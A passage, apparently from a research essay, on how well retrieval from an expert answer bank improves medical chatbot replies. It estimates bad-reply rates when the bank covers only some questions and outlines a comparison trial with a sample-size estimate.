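As a rough illustration, suppose a is the 4 percent that Vollmer and colleagues found and b is 44 percent, the share of unanswerable questions about Minecraft on which models with retrieval failed to abstain correctly. If the bank covers 88 percent of questions, u is 0.88 × 4 + 0.12 × 44, or about 9 percent, and the uncovered 12 percent of questions produce 60 percent of the bad replies. If the bank covers 60 percent, u is 20 percent. A trial that leaves out uncovered questions would find 4 percent in both cases. The two rates come from different models and tasks and count different errors, so only the pattern is meaningful.

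Near misses could also raise a above 4 percent, because Vollmer and colleagues took their questions from the guideline itself, and a bank's entries often leave out conditions that a guideline would state. A count of unsupported claims would miss many of these errors, because the replies match the retrieved entries.

Retrieval may help more when the bank contains unpublished knowledge. *Retrieval-augmented generation in medicine* (2026), a review, reports that research relies mainly on public data and makes limited use of private data. A model may already have learned much of a public guideline in training, which leaves less for retrieval to add. It can't have learned a surgeon's unpublished rule that way, so an entry stating the rule could help even a strong model considerably. Without that entry, the model would have only general knowledge to rely on.

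None of these studies compared one generator's answers to the same real questions with no retrieval, with documents, with a bank of expert answers, and with both. Such a comparison would need users' questions in the order they arrived, including those the bank can't answer, because paraphrases of stored questions guarantee a match. Experts would then judge separately whether the sources support each reply, whether it fits the person asking, and whether it is right. The Bangalore trial had real questions and expert checks, but no version without the bank for comparison.

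Such a test would need about 430 questions for each version to distinguish a 10 percent rate of bad replies from a 5 percent rate, with the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It could need fewer if every version answered the same questions. The Bangalore trial produced enough messages for this, and a hospital could generate the extra replies from its log without sending them to patients. The test would mainly require experts' time. Labelling some 120 claims for HALLUHARD took about ten hours because the students had to understand whole research papers, but a doctor checking a reply against an entry would have only a few sentences to read.
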